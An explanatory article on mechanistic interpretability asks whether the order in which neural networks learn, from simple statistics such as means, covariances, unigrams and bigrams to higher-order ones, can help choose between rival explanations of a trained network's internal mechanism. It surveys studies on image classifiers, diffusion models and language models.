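# What the order in which a neural network learns says about the mechanism it ends up with

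## Why look at the order of learning to find out what a network does inside?

Neural networks learn from examples, and they tend to learn simple regularities in the data before complicated ones. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what computation a trained network carries out internally. Most researchers in the field study only the finished network. Some have proposed that the order in which the network learned is also evidence, and that it could help when the results of tests on the finished network fit several explanations.

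### Training, checkpoints and transformers

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, ranging from a few dozen in a toy network to billions in a large language model. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists what goes into training a network: an architecture (the form of the function), a dataset, an objective that measures how well the network is doing, and a rule for updating the weights. The usual objective is a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. A language model's loss is high when it gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next in a text.

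The weights start out random. At each step the training program works out the gradient, which is how much the loss would change for a tiny change in each weight, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for all the weights after step t, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient, and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent. Usually each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which makes it stochastic gradient descent. Engineers choose the ingredients, but nobody decides what any particular weight will do. The network's internal structure results from a very long run of small corrections.

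A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network at one moment during training. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can in principle record every weight, every gradient and every value of the loss, but much less is available in practice. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, complained in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that companies rarely release intermediate checkpoints, and that it is even rarer to see more than one training run of a large model. Much of the research therefore relies on open models such as Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints and training data.

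Nearly all current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describe the design as a set of components that read from and write to a shared channel, the residual stream. The text comes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. Every layer adds something to that list:

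new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes how much to take from each earlier position, then copies over a transformed version of the information there. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a block of neurons that works on each position separately, and researchers often find stored facts in it. Because the contributions of heads and neurons add up, a researcher can delete or overwrite the output of one head or neuron and see how the prediction changes.

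A mechanism is the computation inside a trained network that produces a given behaviour. Describing it means naming its parts and explaining how they interact. A well-known example is how many language models continue repeated text, predicting C after the sequence A B C A B. In the standard account, a previous-token head in an early layer copies information about each word to the position after it, so the position of C is marked "preceded by B". In a later layer, an induction head attends from the current B to the position with that mark and predicts the word there, C. This explanation is causal, so if it is right, deleting the previous-token head should make the prediction fail. It also implies that the previous-token head is a prerequisite for the induction head, which has no mark to find until the previous-token head supplies one.

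Researchers often describe the parts and connections that produce a behaviour as a circuit, a subset of the network that is enough to reproduce that behaviour. A circuit shows where the computation happens, but researchers have to establish separately what each part computes. Both questions can have more than one answer.

### When several explanations fit the same network

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine a unique set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in a similar sense, meaning that the field's own tests leave only one explanation for a given behaviour of a given network. They used networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes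 XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Méloux and colleagues followed both of the strategies that researchers use on larger models. In the first, they searched for circuits that reproduced the network's output, then assigned each neuron a logic gate consistent with its activity. They found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly, each with 535.8 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations of one tiny network. In the second, they started with an algorithm and searched for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced the value of an intermediate step with its value on a different input, did the same to the matching neurons, and checked whether the two outputs still agreed. With only two candidate algorithms, 159 ways of matching algorithm to neurons passed this test without a single error.

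Those two algorithms are an example of incompatible explanations. The first checks whether the inputs A and B are "not both 1" and whether "at least one is 1", and outputs 1 if both statements are true. The second checks "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 if either is true. They give the same output on every input, but when A = 1 and B = 0, both of the first algorithm's intermediate statements are true and only one of the second's is. The two explanations therefore differ about what the network has worked out halfway through, even though each has a perfect score.

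The listed explanations can differ even on what a single neuron does. In one, a neuron is a NAND gate (off only when both inputs are 1), while in another the same neuron is a NOR gate (on only when both are 0). This could happen if the neuron is very active when both inputs are 0, moderately active when one is 1, and quiet when both are 1. It is then a NAND gate if moderate activity counts as "on" and a NOR gate if it counts as "off", and no measurement of the neuron contradicts either reading.

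This problem is called non-identifiability, which means that two or more incompatible mechanisms pass every test that researchers apply to the trained network. From the smallest to the largest networks they tried, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Part of a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, contained 3,209 circuits. Méloux and colleagues report in their conference summary that the problem remained when they varied the length of training, the noise, and the number of tasks. These results leave open whether researchers could use a record of the training to choose among the explanations.

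Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they differ in the circuit or in the mapping, so two circuits that differ by one connection count separately even if they carry out the same algorithm. For someone who only wants to know the algorithm, many of the 45,543 explanations may be near-duplicates. This concern applies much less to the two rival XOR explanations, because they describe different algorithms.

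The same caution applies to real language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, changing only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits looked different for rare and common tokens, yet connections found with one kind also worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They concluded that the different circuits reflect a single mechanism.

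Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons in models answering two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Overwriting all 12 neurons with their values from the first step often shifted the answer from Scar to Simba. Among the questions where this happened, two subsets with no neuron in common could each cause the shift alone in 3 of 10 cases in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in a third. Yavuz identified these pairs from the scores the models gave the two answers and did not check them on generated text. The pairs are evidence of redundancy, which is not quite the same as two rival algorithms.

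*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. So there is good evidence that the list of parts in a realistic model is not unique. The evidence that one network can contain truly different algorithms is weaker and comes mostly from toy cases, because only those can be searched exhaustively.

Méloux and colleagues allow that this may not matter if an explanation is only needed to predict or control the network. If the aim is to understand what the network computes, they suggest using stricter criteria or combining several kinds of evidence. Training history could be one of those kinds.

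### The proposal to use training history

Saphra made the case for studying the order of learning in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. The essay opens with a belief Europeans held for centuries, that a cuckoo honoured another bird by laying an egg in its nest, because the host could then show Christian hospitality. We now know how the cuckoo's habit evolved, and that the host is being tricked. Saphra argues that interpretability researchers tell the same kind of story as those Europeans when they look only at a model's final state.

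She borrows several ideas from evolution. A structure in a network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, if it was useful early in training but no longer is. It may also be a side effect that never had a function. Some structures can develop only after others, as a complex eye can evolve only after the ability to sense light.

Saphra gives an example from grammar of choosing between explanations. In some language models, words that are close together on a sentence's syntax tree also have similar internal representations. The model may group words by syntax, or the pattern may only reflect how often words occur together, as "football" and "match" often do and "uncle" and "football" do not. Saphra argues that training history favours the syntactic explanation for some models, because they pick up local information early and learn long-distance relations more easily when these can build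 on short, familiar phrases. She writes that one "can be more confident" in this explanation, which seems about right. A frequency-based learner would also pick up short phrases early, so the evidence for syntax comes mostly from the finding about long-distance relations.

In the essay's other example, Saphra and her coauthors had trained text classifiers many times from different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run) and found that the results fell into clusters that generalised differently. The clusters could have been different solutions, or one solution at two stages, with the slower runs still moving towards the later stage. Tests on the final models alone could not have shown how the models changed during training, but the checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more closely tied to it as training went on. Slow progress alone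 would not explain this, though some models did move to the better cluster.

The practical advice is only to repeat, on several checkpoints, whatever analysis one would run on the final model. But watching one part appear before another does not show that the second needed the first. "Causal claims require interventions!", Saphra writes, comparing this to antibiotic resistance, which biologists study by deliberately exposing bacteria to antibiotics instead of waiting for resistance to arise. The finished model is enough to establish other claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property of the text or that some piece of information can still be read out.

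Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) turn this advice into a programme for the whole field in *Position*, a conference paper co-written by Saphra. They want researchers to ask "why did the model develop this behavior?" as well as why it gave a certain output. When researchers find a circuit in one model, they typically don't know whether it exists in a larger model, in a run with another random seed, or at an earlier checkpoint. Biderman, Khan and colleagues also point out that two popular families of interpretability tools, sparse autoencoders and saliency maps, produce plausible interpretations of untrained networks with random weights. An interpretation that looks just as good on an untrained network is weak evidence of what a network learned in training.

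Biderman and colleagues want researchers to predict a model's properties from its training setup, then to correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually to design training that reliably produces the properties they want. But they note that researchers can make predictions by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing what causes the trend. Researchers could likewise predict the order in which a network learns without knowing what causes that order.

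Barez and colleagues state the proposal most directly when they list the ability to "distinguish competing explanations" among the uses of checkpoints. Saphra, Biderman and Barez co-wrote both the survey and the position paper, so the agreement between these works is weaker evidence than it looks, and the case has to rest on the experiments.

### Three claims to keep apart

The proposal combines three claims, and evidence for one of them does not automatically support the others.

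One reason to look at the order of learning is that it is regular: networks with different random starting weights, or of different sizes, go through the same stages. "Order" can refer to behaviours, such as predicting common word pairs correctly, or to parts, such as attention heads, and the two orders may differ. Behaviours are easier to track because they show in the output. To track a part, researchers need a measure that detects it. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from an analysis of the finished mechanism, then apply them to earlier checkpoints. An order found this way already assumes some of the explanation it is supposed to test.

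Another claim is that a regular order of learning makes some mechanisms more probable than others. This claim is about priors, the probabilities one gives to hypotheses before looking at a particular piece of evidence. If two mechanisms fit a finished network equally well, someone who knows what training usually produces might still start with 80% on one and 20% on the other.

The order of learning can help us choose between rival mechanisms only if it is regular and the mechanisms lead us to expect different orders. Suppose a network learning XOR spends a long stretch of training getting everything right except the case where both inputs are 1. It is then computing "at least one is 1", which is an intermediate step in one of the two XOR algorithms but not the other. That would be some reason to prefer the first algorithm, though not a conclusive one, because the network might have reorganised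 itself later. If both algorithms fitted equally well at every checkpoint, the history would not help us choose between them.

The strongest claim is that the order of learning can rule out a mechanism. If a mechanism cannot work without a certain part, and the network showed the behaviour before it had that part, then that mechanism did not produce the behaviour at that time. The record of a single network is enough to show this, so the order need not be the same across runs. But the mechanism must always need the part, not just usually include it, and the part must have been absent rather than too weak for the measurement to detect. Even then, the network may have produced the behaviour in some other way early on and switched to the suspected mechanism later.

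## What does it mean to learn simple statistics first, and do image models do it?

Researchers have proposed several simplicity biases for neural networks, based on different meanings of "simple". In the one that matters most here, a statistic of the training data is simpler if it relates fewer variables at once. Researchers first tested this bias in detail on image classifiers.

### Moments and the order of a statistic

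A network receives a small colour photograph as a list of numbers x1, x2, x3, ..., one for each colour channel of each pixel. A moment is the average, over many images, of one of these numbers or of several multiplied together. The average brightness of the top-left pixel is a first-order moment. The average product of two pixels is a second-order moment, the average product of three is third-order, and so on.

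It is often useful to subtract the part of a moment that lower orders already account for. For two variables this gives the covariance, where E stands for the average:

cov(x1, x2) = E[x1 x2] − E[x1] E[x2]

The covariance is positive if the two pixels tend to be brighter than usual in the same images. Similar subtractions at third order and above give quantities called cumulants. A Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, or its version for many variables) is completely determined by its means and covariances, because its cumulants above second order are all zero. New images drawn from a Gaussian fitted to a set of images therefore preserve only the means and covariances of the original set.

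A small example with three inputs shows why the order matters. Each input is +1 or −1, all eight combinations are equally common, and there are three possible rules for sorting the combinations into a positive and a negative class. The table gives the averages in the positive class, then in the negative class.

| The class is the sign of | Average of x1 | Average of x1x2 | Average of x1x2x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
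| x1 | +1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| x1x2 | 0, 0 | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| x1x2x3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | +1, −1 |

If x1 decides the class, the mean of x1 is enough to tell the classes apart. If x1x2 decides it, every mean is 0 in both classes, and only the covariance of x1 and x2 differs. (This is the XOR problem again, with −1 and +1 in place of 0 and 1.)

If the product x1x2x3 determines the label, the positive class contains (+,+,+), (+,−,−), (−,+,−) and (−,−,+). Each input is +1 in two of these and −1 in the other two, and each pair of inputs agrees in two and disagrees in two. The same holds for the negative class, so the two classes have identical means and covariances, and a learner that knew only these statistics could do no better than guess.

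Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, conjectured that a network learning to classify "discriminates its inputs using increasingly higher-order input statistics as training progresses". They called this the distributional simplicity bias.

Suppose a dataset has six inputs and all three kinds of clue. The sign of x1 matches the class 80% of the time, the sign of x2x3 matches it 90% of the time, and the sign of x4x5x6 always matches it. If the conjecture is right, the network will rely on x1 first and on x4x5x6 last, even though x4x5x6 is the only perfect clue. Flipping the sign of x4 would then have no effect on the network's predictions early in training but a large effect at the end.

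### Networks trained on simplified copies of the data

Nobody can list the clues in real photographs like this, so Refinetti and colleagues made copies of a dataset that keep some statistics and lose others. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. The crudest copy consists of random images with the same mean as the real images in each class. A second consists of samples from a Gaussian for each class, with the same mean and covariances as the real images. Two other copies are more realistic. One contains images from a generative adversarial network for each class, and the other, cifar5m, contains images from a diffusion model.

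They then trained identical networks from the same starting weights, one on the real photographs and the others on the copies, and tested them all on real photographs. If a network trained on the Gaussian copy does as well as the one trained on the real photographs, the higher-order statistics of the real photographs have not yet improved accuracy.

For ResNet18, a widely used convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image), this was the case for about the first 50 training steps. After that, the network trained on real photographs did better, though the network trained on adversarially generated images matched it for about 1,000 steps and the one trained on cifar5m for about 2,000. Even the best copy eventually leads to lower accuracy than real images. Refinetti and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which a ResNet18 trained on cifar5m reached 89% accuracy on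 real images, against 95% for one trained on real images.

The purely Gaussian stage is very short. Each step used 128 images, so 50 steps cover 6,400 images, or about an eighth of one pass through the training set. The full training lasted 200 passes.

Refinetti and colleagues found the same pattern in a network with two fully connected layers, in the small convolutional network LeNet, in the much deeper DenseNet121, and in a vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches. In the long run, the two-layer network did better on real photographs after training on the Gaussian copy than after training on the adversarial one. This suggests that exact means and covariances helped it more than approximate higher-order statistics. Even LeNet, however, did better after training on the adversarial copy.

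Refinetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and it learned faster but in the same order. They were testing whether the order comes from the random starting weights. When a neuron adds up many inputs with random weights, its output roughly follows a bell curve, which could hide higher-order statistics at first. The pretrained network's weights were instead large and strongly correlated.

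The experiment cannshow that networks learn third-order statistics before fourth-order ones. The ideal test would use a copy with the right statistics up to third order and no cumulants beyond that, but no such distribution exists, because a distribution's cumulants either stop at the first or second order or go on forever. The two realistic copies therefore differ from the Gaussian one in many orders at once.

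The realistic copies probably also have somewhat wrong third- and fourth-order cumulants, yet networks trained on them matched those trained on the original data for much longer than networks trained on the Gaussian copy did. Refinetti and colleagues conclude that networks may use only part of the information at each order.

Results on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, were less clear. The two-layer network and LeNet did equally well on the Gaussian copy and the real data at first, but the deeper networks showed a gap between the two very early. All these comparisons also measure only accuracy, which doesn't show whether two networks that each get 40% of the photographs right are getting the same ones.

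### Networks trained on real images and tested on altered ones

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the design by training networks only on real images and testing the checkpoints on artificial ones. Their results therefore apply to the network one would use in practice, rather than to a similar network trained on blurry noise.

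They proposed two criteria for whether a network uses statistics up to a given order. First, if researchers graft the low-order statistics of class B onto images of class A, the network should classify those images as class B. Second, if researchers delete the higher-order statistics from images, the network should perform no worse.

For grafting, Belrose and colleagues used optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving the samples as little as possible. Suppose that a certain pixel averages 0.6 in airplane images, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.4 in truck images, with a standard deviation of 0.2. An airplane image where this pixel is 0.7 is one standard deviation above average, so the edit changes the pixel to 0.6, which is one standard deviation above average for a truck. For a whole image the formula is

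T(x) = A(x − μP) + μQ

Here μP and μQ are the mean images of the original and target classes, and A is a matrix computed from the covariances of both. After the edit, the airplanes as a group have exactly the same means and covariances as trucks, though a person may still see an airplane.

A milder edit adjusts each pixel separately to give it the range of values it has in the target class, while leaving the relations between pixels mostly intact. When Belrose and colleagues edited a photograph of a Pekinese towards the goldfish class in this way, the grass became slightly darker and the fur reddish, but the animal was still obviously a dog.

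For deletion, they used maximum-entropy sampling, drawing images that have the required statistics and are otherwise as random as possible. Fixing only the means and covariances gives a Gaussian, which can produce pixel values outside the range an image file allows, so they also wrote an optimisation program that keeps every pixel within that range. The same program can match third-order statistics, which partly makes up for the copy that Refinetti and colleagues could not build. To keep only first-order information, they drew each pixel independently from the values it takes in that class. This preserves each pixel's full distribution of values, including its mean, but removes any relation between pixels.

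The experiments used two modern architectures, ConvNeXt V2 (which is convolutional) and Swin Transformer V2, each in five sizes, plus a third architecture trained with a different optimiser as a check. On CIFAR-10, guessing would put 10% of edited images in the target class. A network that ignored the edit would put far fewer there, because it would recognise the original class. After 1,024 training steps, ConvNeXt classified over 40% of the images with grafted means and covariances as the target class. The pixel-by-pixel edit worked between roughly 16 and 4,096 steps and was most effective at about 512.

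That 40% is well above chance but still a minority. A matrix that changes covariances also changes higher-order statistics to some extent, so the edit does not test covariances alone. The deletion tests do not have this weakness and gave the same order. Accuracy on images with only first-order information peaked earlier, and at a lower level, than accuracy on images that also had the right covariances.

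On some datasets, some models in early training were more accurate on images made of independent pixels than on real ones. This makes sense if the network mostly adds up evidence from single pixels. Independent noise in thousands of pixels largely cancels out, but neighbouring pixels in a real photograph are too bright or too dark together, so their errors cancel less.

Later in training the networks became less sensitive to low-order statistics. Their accuracy on the artificial images fell, often to below the 10% that guessing would give. The size of the model made remarkably little difference to these curves, but the dataset made more:

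- On MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing), accuracy fell only a little. Belrose and colleagues think this is because means and covariances are enough to produce realistic images of these simple objects. The artificial digits are easy to read, while artificial CIFAR-10 images look nothing like airplanes or cats.
- On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, no model ever beat chance on the first-order images. House numbers come in so many colours, fonts and backgrounds that the average pixel probably says little about the digit.

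The SVHN result is consistent with the bias, because a network can only exploit low-order statistics first if they differ between the classes. The result resembles the toy problem where x1x2 decides the class and the means are useless.

We cannot tell from accuracy alone why it later falls. The network may have lost whatever it used to detect means and covariances, or it may still have it, but newer parts now outweigh it on images as strange as these.

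### The same order in a model that generates images

The original conjecture was about classifiers. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) found a similar order in a diffusion model, which has no classes to tell apart. To train a diffusion model to remove noise, a program adds random noise to an image, and the network has to predict that noise. The trained network can then generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

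Bardone and colleagues trained a U-Net, a convolutional network common in diffusion models, to denoise greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. During training they measured its loss on real test images and on two Gaussian copies, one with the right mean only and one with the right mean and covariances. At first the loss was the same on all three. Then it stopped improving on the copy with only the right mean, while the losses on the other two stayed together until about step 1,000. Up to that point, the network was using nothing more complicated than pairwise relations between pixels. After that it did better on the real images, so it must have been using higher-order statistics, which the Gaussian copies lack. The sequence was the same on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, though the curves were noisier.

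In their survey, Barez and colleagues state the bias as a general fact about networks trained with stochastic gradient descent. For images, there is good evidence that networks learn means and covariances before higher-order statistics. Two opposite experimental designs give this result on several architectures, in both classification and generation. The evidence is weaker that networks then learn third-order statistics, fourth-order statistics and so on in sequence. Nearly all of the evidence comes from small images. The size of a covariance matrix grows with the fourth power of an image's width, and Belrose and colleagues used images no larger than 64 by 64 pixels.

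### Knowing the statistic does not identify the mechanism

In all these experiments, researchers change the data and observe the network's output. Because they alter the covariances directly, they can show that the network's behaviour at a given checkpoint causally depends on them. The experiments do not show which neurons or filters compute anything from those covariances, or how.

In the XOR example, suppose a network has just learned to classify inputs by x1x2. A grafting test would show that it now uses a second-order statistic. But the two XOR algorithms in Méloux and colleagues' study both use that statistic, and their outputs never differ, so neither grafting nor deletion could tell them apart at any order.

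These experiments therefore show the order in which networks learn behaviours, but not the order in which they learn the parts of their mechanism. Refinetti and colleagues suggest comparing the internal layers of networks trained on the different copies as a step towards finding the order for parts.

The timing can still be informative. If the network's answers don't yet depend on x1x2, no complete XOR mechanism is controlling its output, though parts of one may already exist.

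### How this differs from spectral bias

Another well-known simplicity bias, easily confused with this one, also predicts that networks learn coarse things first. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* that networks tend to learn low-frequency functions before high-frequency ones. Frequency here means how rapidly the output rises and falls as the input changes. They trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, from 200 evenly spaced points. The network fitted the lower-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as tall as the lowest-frequency one.

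Spectral bias is about the shape of the function that the network computes, while the distributional bias is about which statistics of the data affect it. In the toy problem they happen to agree. The product x1x2x3 has the highest order, and it also changes as rapidly as possible, because flipping any one input flips the answer. But they can come apart:

- The sine-wave network has a single input. There are no other inputs for it to covary with, so ranking statistics by the number of variables they relate gives no reason to expect slow waves before fast ones.
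- Refinetti and colleagues also studied a single artificial neuron, which can only separate two classes with a straight line. The line stayed straight throughout training, so the boundary never became more complicated. Yet its angle depended at first only on the class means, then also on the covariances, and finally on higher-order statistics.

Real image classifiers seem to have both biases. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) measured spectral bias in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also distinguishes the frequency of the learned function from the frequency of an image, which is how rapidly brightness varies across the picture. A blurry photograph has low image frequency, but a classifier's answer could still change abruptly between two blurry photographs.

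Some researchers use "spectral bias" for another order of learning, within the covariances. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, split the covariances of a dataset into independent patterns of variation. In photographs of faces, these range from coarse outlines, which have the most variance, to fine textures, which have the least. They showed that simple linear denoisers learn each pattern in a time roughly inversely proportional to its variance, so a pattern with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long.

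Fully connected diffusion networks showed a weaker version of this on real photographs. Convolutional U-Nets hardly showed it, and the patterns whose variance had to grow all grew at nearly the same time. Yet Bardone and colleagues' U-Net did learn covariances before higher-order statistics. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different measurements and mostly different images, but it suggests that a network can learn pairwise statistics first without learning coarse patterns before fine ones.

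Biderman and colleagues conclude that neither bias is a straightforward generalisation of the other. They suggest that a single tendency might explain both: networks may favour patterns that occur unusually often in their data, and the patterns common in nature may happen to be easy to describe with low-order statistics and low frequencies.

Biderman and colleagues leave this open, along with a question about a protein model. OpenFold, which predicts protein shapes, seems to learn the dimensions of space one after another, so its early checkpoints produce something like flattened versions of the final structure. This looks like a simplicity bias, but they say it is unclear which branch of the research it belongs to, or whether existing theory could have predicted it.

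## Do language models learn word frequencies, then word pairs, then longer contexts?

Text has simple statistics, such as how often each word occurs, which words tend to follow which, and so on for longer sequences. Several research groups have compared language models with predictors that use only these statistics. Early in training, the models come to resemble these predictors one after another, starting with the simplest. It is less clear whether the context they use grows by exactly one word at a time.

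### Comparing a network with an n-gram model

An n-gram model predicts the next word from only the previous n − 1 words, using counts from a text. Suppose the training text is "the cat sat the cat ran the dog sat". "Cat" makes up 2 of the 9 words, so a unigram model, which ignores context, gives it a probability of 2/9. A bigram model uses the previous word. "The" occurs three times and "cat" follows it twice, so after "the" the bigram model gives "cat" a probability of 2/3.

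Now suppose that a partly trained network makes the predictions in the last column:

| Next word after "the" | Unigram model | Bigram model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3/9 | 0 | 1/12 |
| cat | 2/9 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| sat | 2/9 | 0 | 1/12 |
| dog | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| ran | 1/9 | 0 | 1/12 |

A common measure of how far the network is from each model is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(w) log2[q(w)/p(w)]

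Here q(w) is the probability the n-gram model gives word w, and p(w) is the probability the network gives it. Words with q(w) = 0 add nothing to the sum. The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions. For the bigram model, it is (2/3) log2(4/3) + (1/3) log2(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. The same calculation for the unigram model gives about 0.64 bits, so after "the" this network is closer to the bigram model. In a real study, researchers average the divergence over many thousands of positions and repeat the measurement at every checkpoint.

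### N-gram frequencies are moments

In images, the order of a statistic is the number of pixels it relates. Belrose and colleagues proved that n-grams fit the same scheme. The proof uses one-hot encoding, which represents a word as a list with one entry per vocabulary word. The word's own entry is 1 and the others are 0. If the vocabulary contains only "apple" and "pear", the text "apple apple pear" becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1.

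Each entry is now a variable, like the brightness of a pixel. The average over many texts of the entry for "the first word is pear" is the probability that the first word is "pear". The product of this entry and the one for "the third word is apple" is 1 only when both statements are true, so its average, a second-order moment, is the probability of finding both words in those places. By the theorem, every moment of one-hot text is an n-gram frequency, and vice versa.

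Language models turn each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. According to a second theorem, if two collections of text have the same n-gram frequencies up to some order, their embeddings have the same moments up to that order.

The distributional simplicity bias therefore predicts that a language model will learn unigrams, then bigrams, then trigrams. The theorems do not show that this happens, because they describe the data, not training. They also use a wider definition of n-gram than usual. A pair of words with a gap between them, such as "the" and "dog" in "the old dog", counts as a second-order statistic, although a bigram model would not capture it.

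### Early evidence for a unigram stage and a bigram stage

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) compared how networks and children learn words. They trained two transformers and two LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, and measured their predictions at about 200 points in training. All four networks' predictions first approached those of a unigram model, which uses only word frequencies, and then moved away from them. Later they came closest to the predictions of a bigram model, which uses only the previous word, before moving away from those too.

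One LSTM's predictions for the rare word "lollipop" show that the networks were matching word frequencies, not just getting better at prediction. An untrained network gives every word roughly the same probability. Early in training, the LSTM gave "lollipop" a lower probability than that, even in sentences where it was the correct answer.

The divergence from the bigram model also fell during the unigram stage, but this was weak evidence that the networks were learning bigrams. Common words are common after most other words, so the two n-gram models make partly similar predictions, and a network that learns only word frequencies will move closer to both. Chang and Bergen found better evidence slightly later in training, when the networks were moving away from the unigram model but still approaching the bigram model.

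*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) extended the comparison to sequences of five words. In five training runs of a GPT-2-style transformer, similarity to the n-gram models peaked in order from n = 1 to n = 5. The stages were also visible in the text the models generated. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens they produced were "the", commas or full stops. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their outputs contained the phrase "of the first".

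Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, found a complication in this pattern. They used pairs of sentences, such as "Galileo had talked to Bell" and "This car had talked to Bell", where a model should give the acceptable sentence a higher probability. They recorded a small transformer's accuracy on 67 kinds of contrast during training and correlated these 67 scores with those of simpler predictors.

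The network's correlation with the unigram model was strong at first but soon dropped, and from some point on the network resembled the bigram model more than any other n-gram model. Early in training, it was more similar to two other predictors than to any n-gram model. One was a "bag of words" predictor, which uses all the preceding words but ignores their order, and the other did the same with only the last five words. Later, the n-gram models resembled the network more than either of these did. The network therefore seems to have relied at first more on which words came before than on their order.

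Both predictors were small transformers, so they may have resembled the network for reasons unrelated to word order. Even if the result is right, it may not contradict the simplicity bias. A predictor could add up how strongly each earlier word suggests the next one. This relates only two words at a time, so it uses second-order statistics in the wider sense of the theorem. But the bag-of-words transformer could also have combined several earlier words, and the experiment does not show whether it did.

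### Pythia models tested on artificial text

Belrose and colleagues repeated their deletion test with language models. They counted tokens and token pairs in the Pythia models' training text and used the counts to generate nonsense texts of about 2,000 tokens. In the unigram texts, each token is drawn at random according to its frequency in the training text. In the bigram texts, each token depends only on the one before it. The researchers then measured the loss of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on both kinds of text.

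The best strategy on unigram text is to predict the unigram frequencies at every position, so a low loss on it means that the network is behaving like a unigram model. The loss on both kinds of text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, first on the unigram text and then on the bigram text. It then rose until about step 1,000, probably because the networks were relying more on patterns that these texts lack. The random seed made very little difference. Both low points came within the first 0.2% of Pythia's training, which used about 2 million tokens per step.

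After step 1,000 the loss fell again. Belrose and colleagues think this was because the networks had learned to adapt to the text in front of them, an ability called in-context learning, rather than because they had returned to simple statistics. If so, their predictions should improve as they get further into a nonsense text. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss was about the same at every position early in training, but at later checkpoints it fell over the course of the text. On unigram text, this drop appeared to some extent by step 1,000 and became clearer after step 8,000. On bigram text, it appeared only after step 8,000.

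This evidence is only correlational, as they acknowledge. But if they are right, an early checkpoint can do well on unigram text because it treats all text as unigram text, whereas a late one can do well because it detects that this particular text is unigram.

The loss on texts generated from three- and four-token statistics did not rise again after falling, though it levelled off for a while on the three-token texts. The experiment therefore gives clear evidence of a learning order only for unigrams and bigrams.

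### Text with limited interactions between words

Counting longer sequences quickly becomes impractical because the number of possible sequences multiplies with every extra word. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) avoided counting by training a deliberately limited network and using it to make simplified copies, or "clones", of a text collection.

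In the limited network, the weight an attention head gives each position does not depend on the words there, so a single layer can relate the missing word to only one other word at a time. Between layers, the network squares its numbers. Squaring a sum of contributions from several words gives products of two contributions, so two layers can relate the missing word to two others at once. With n layers, the network can relate up to 2^(n−1) + 1 words, including the missing one, which makes 3, 9 and 33 words for two, four and six layers.

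To make a clone, Rende and colleagues took texts from TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English, and repeatedly hid one word and used the limited network to propose a replacement. After 20 passes, the clone limited to three-word interactions contained passages like "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". Neighbouring words often go together, but the sentence as a whole makes no sense.

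They then trained an ordinary transformer to fill in missing words in the original stories and tested it on the clones:

- Until about step 6,000, the loss was almost the same on every clone.
- On the three-word clone, it hardly improved after step 10,000.
- On the nine-word clone, it levelled off at about step 30,000.
- On the 33-word clone, it was still falling when training ended.

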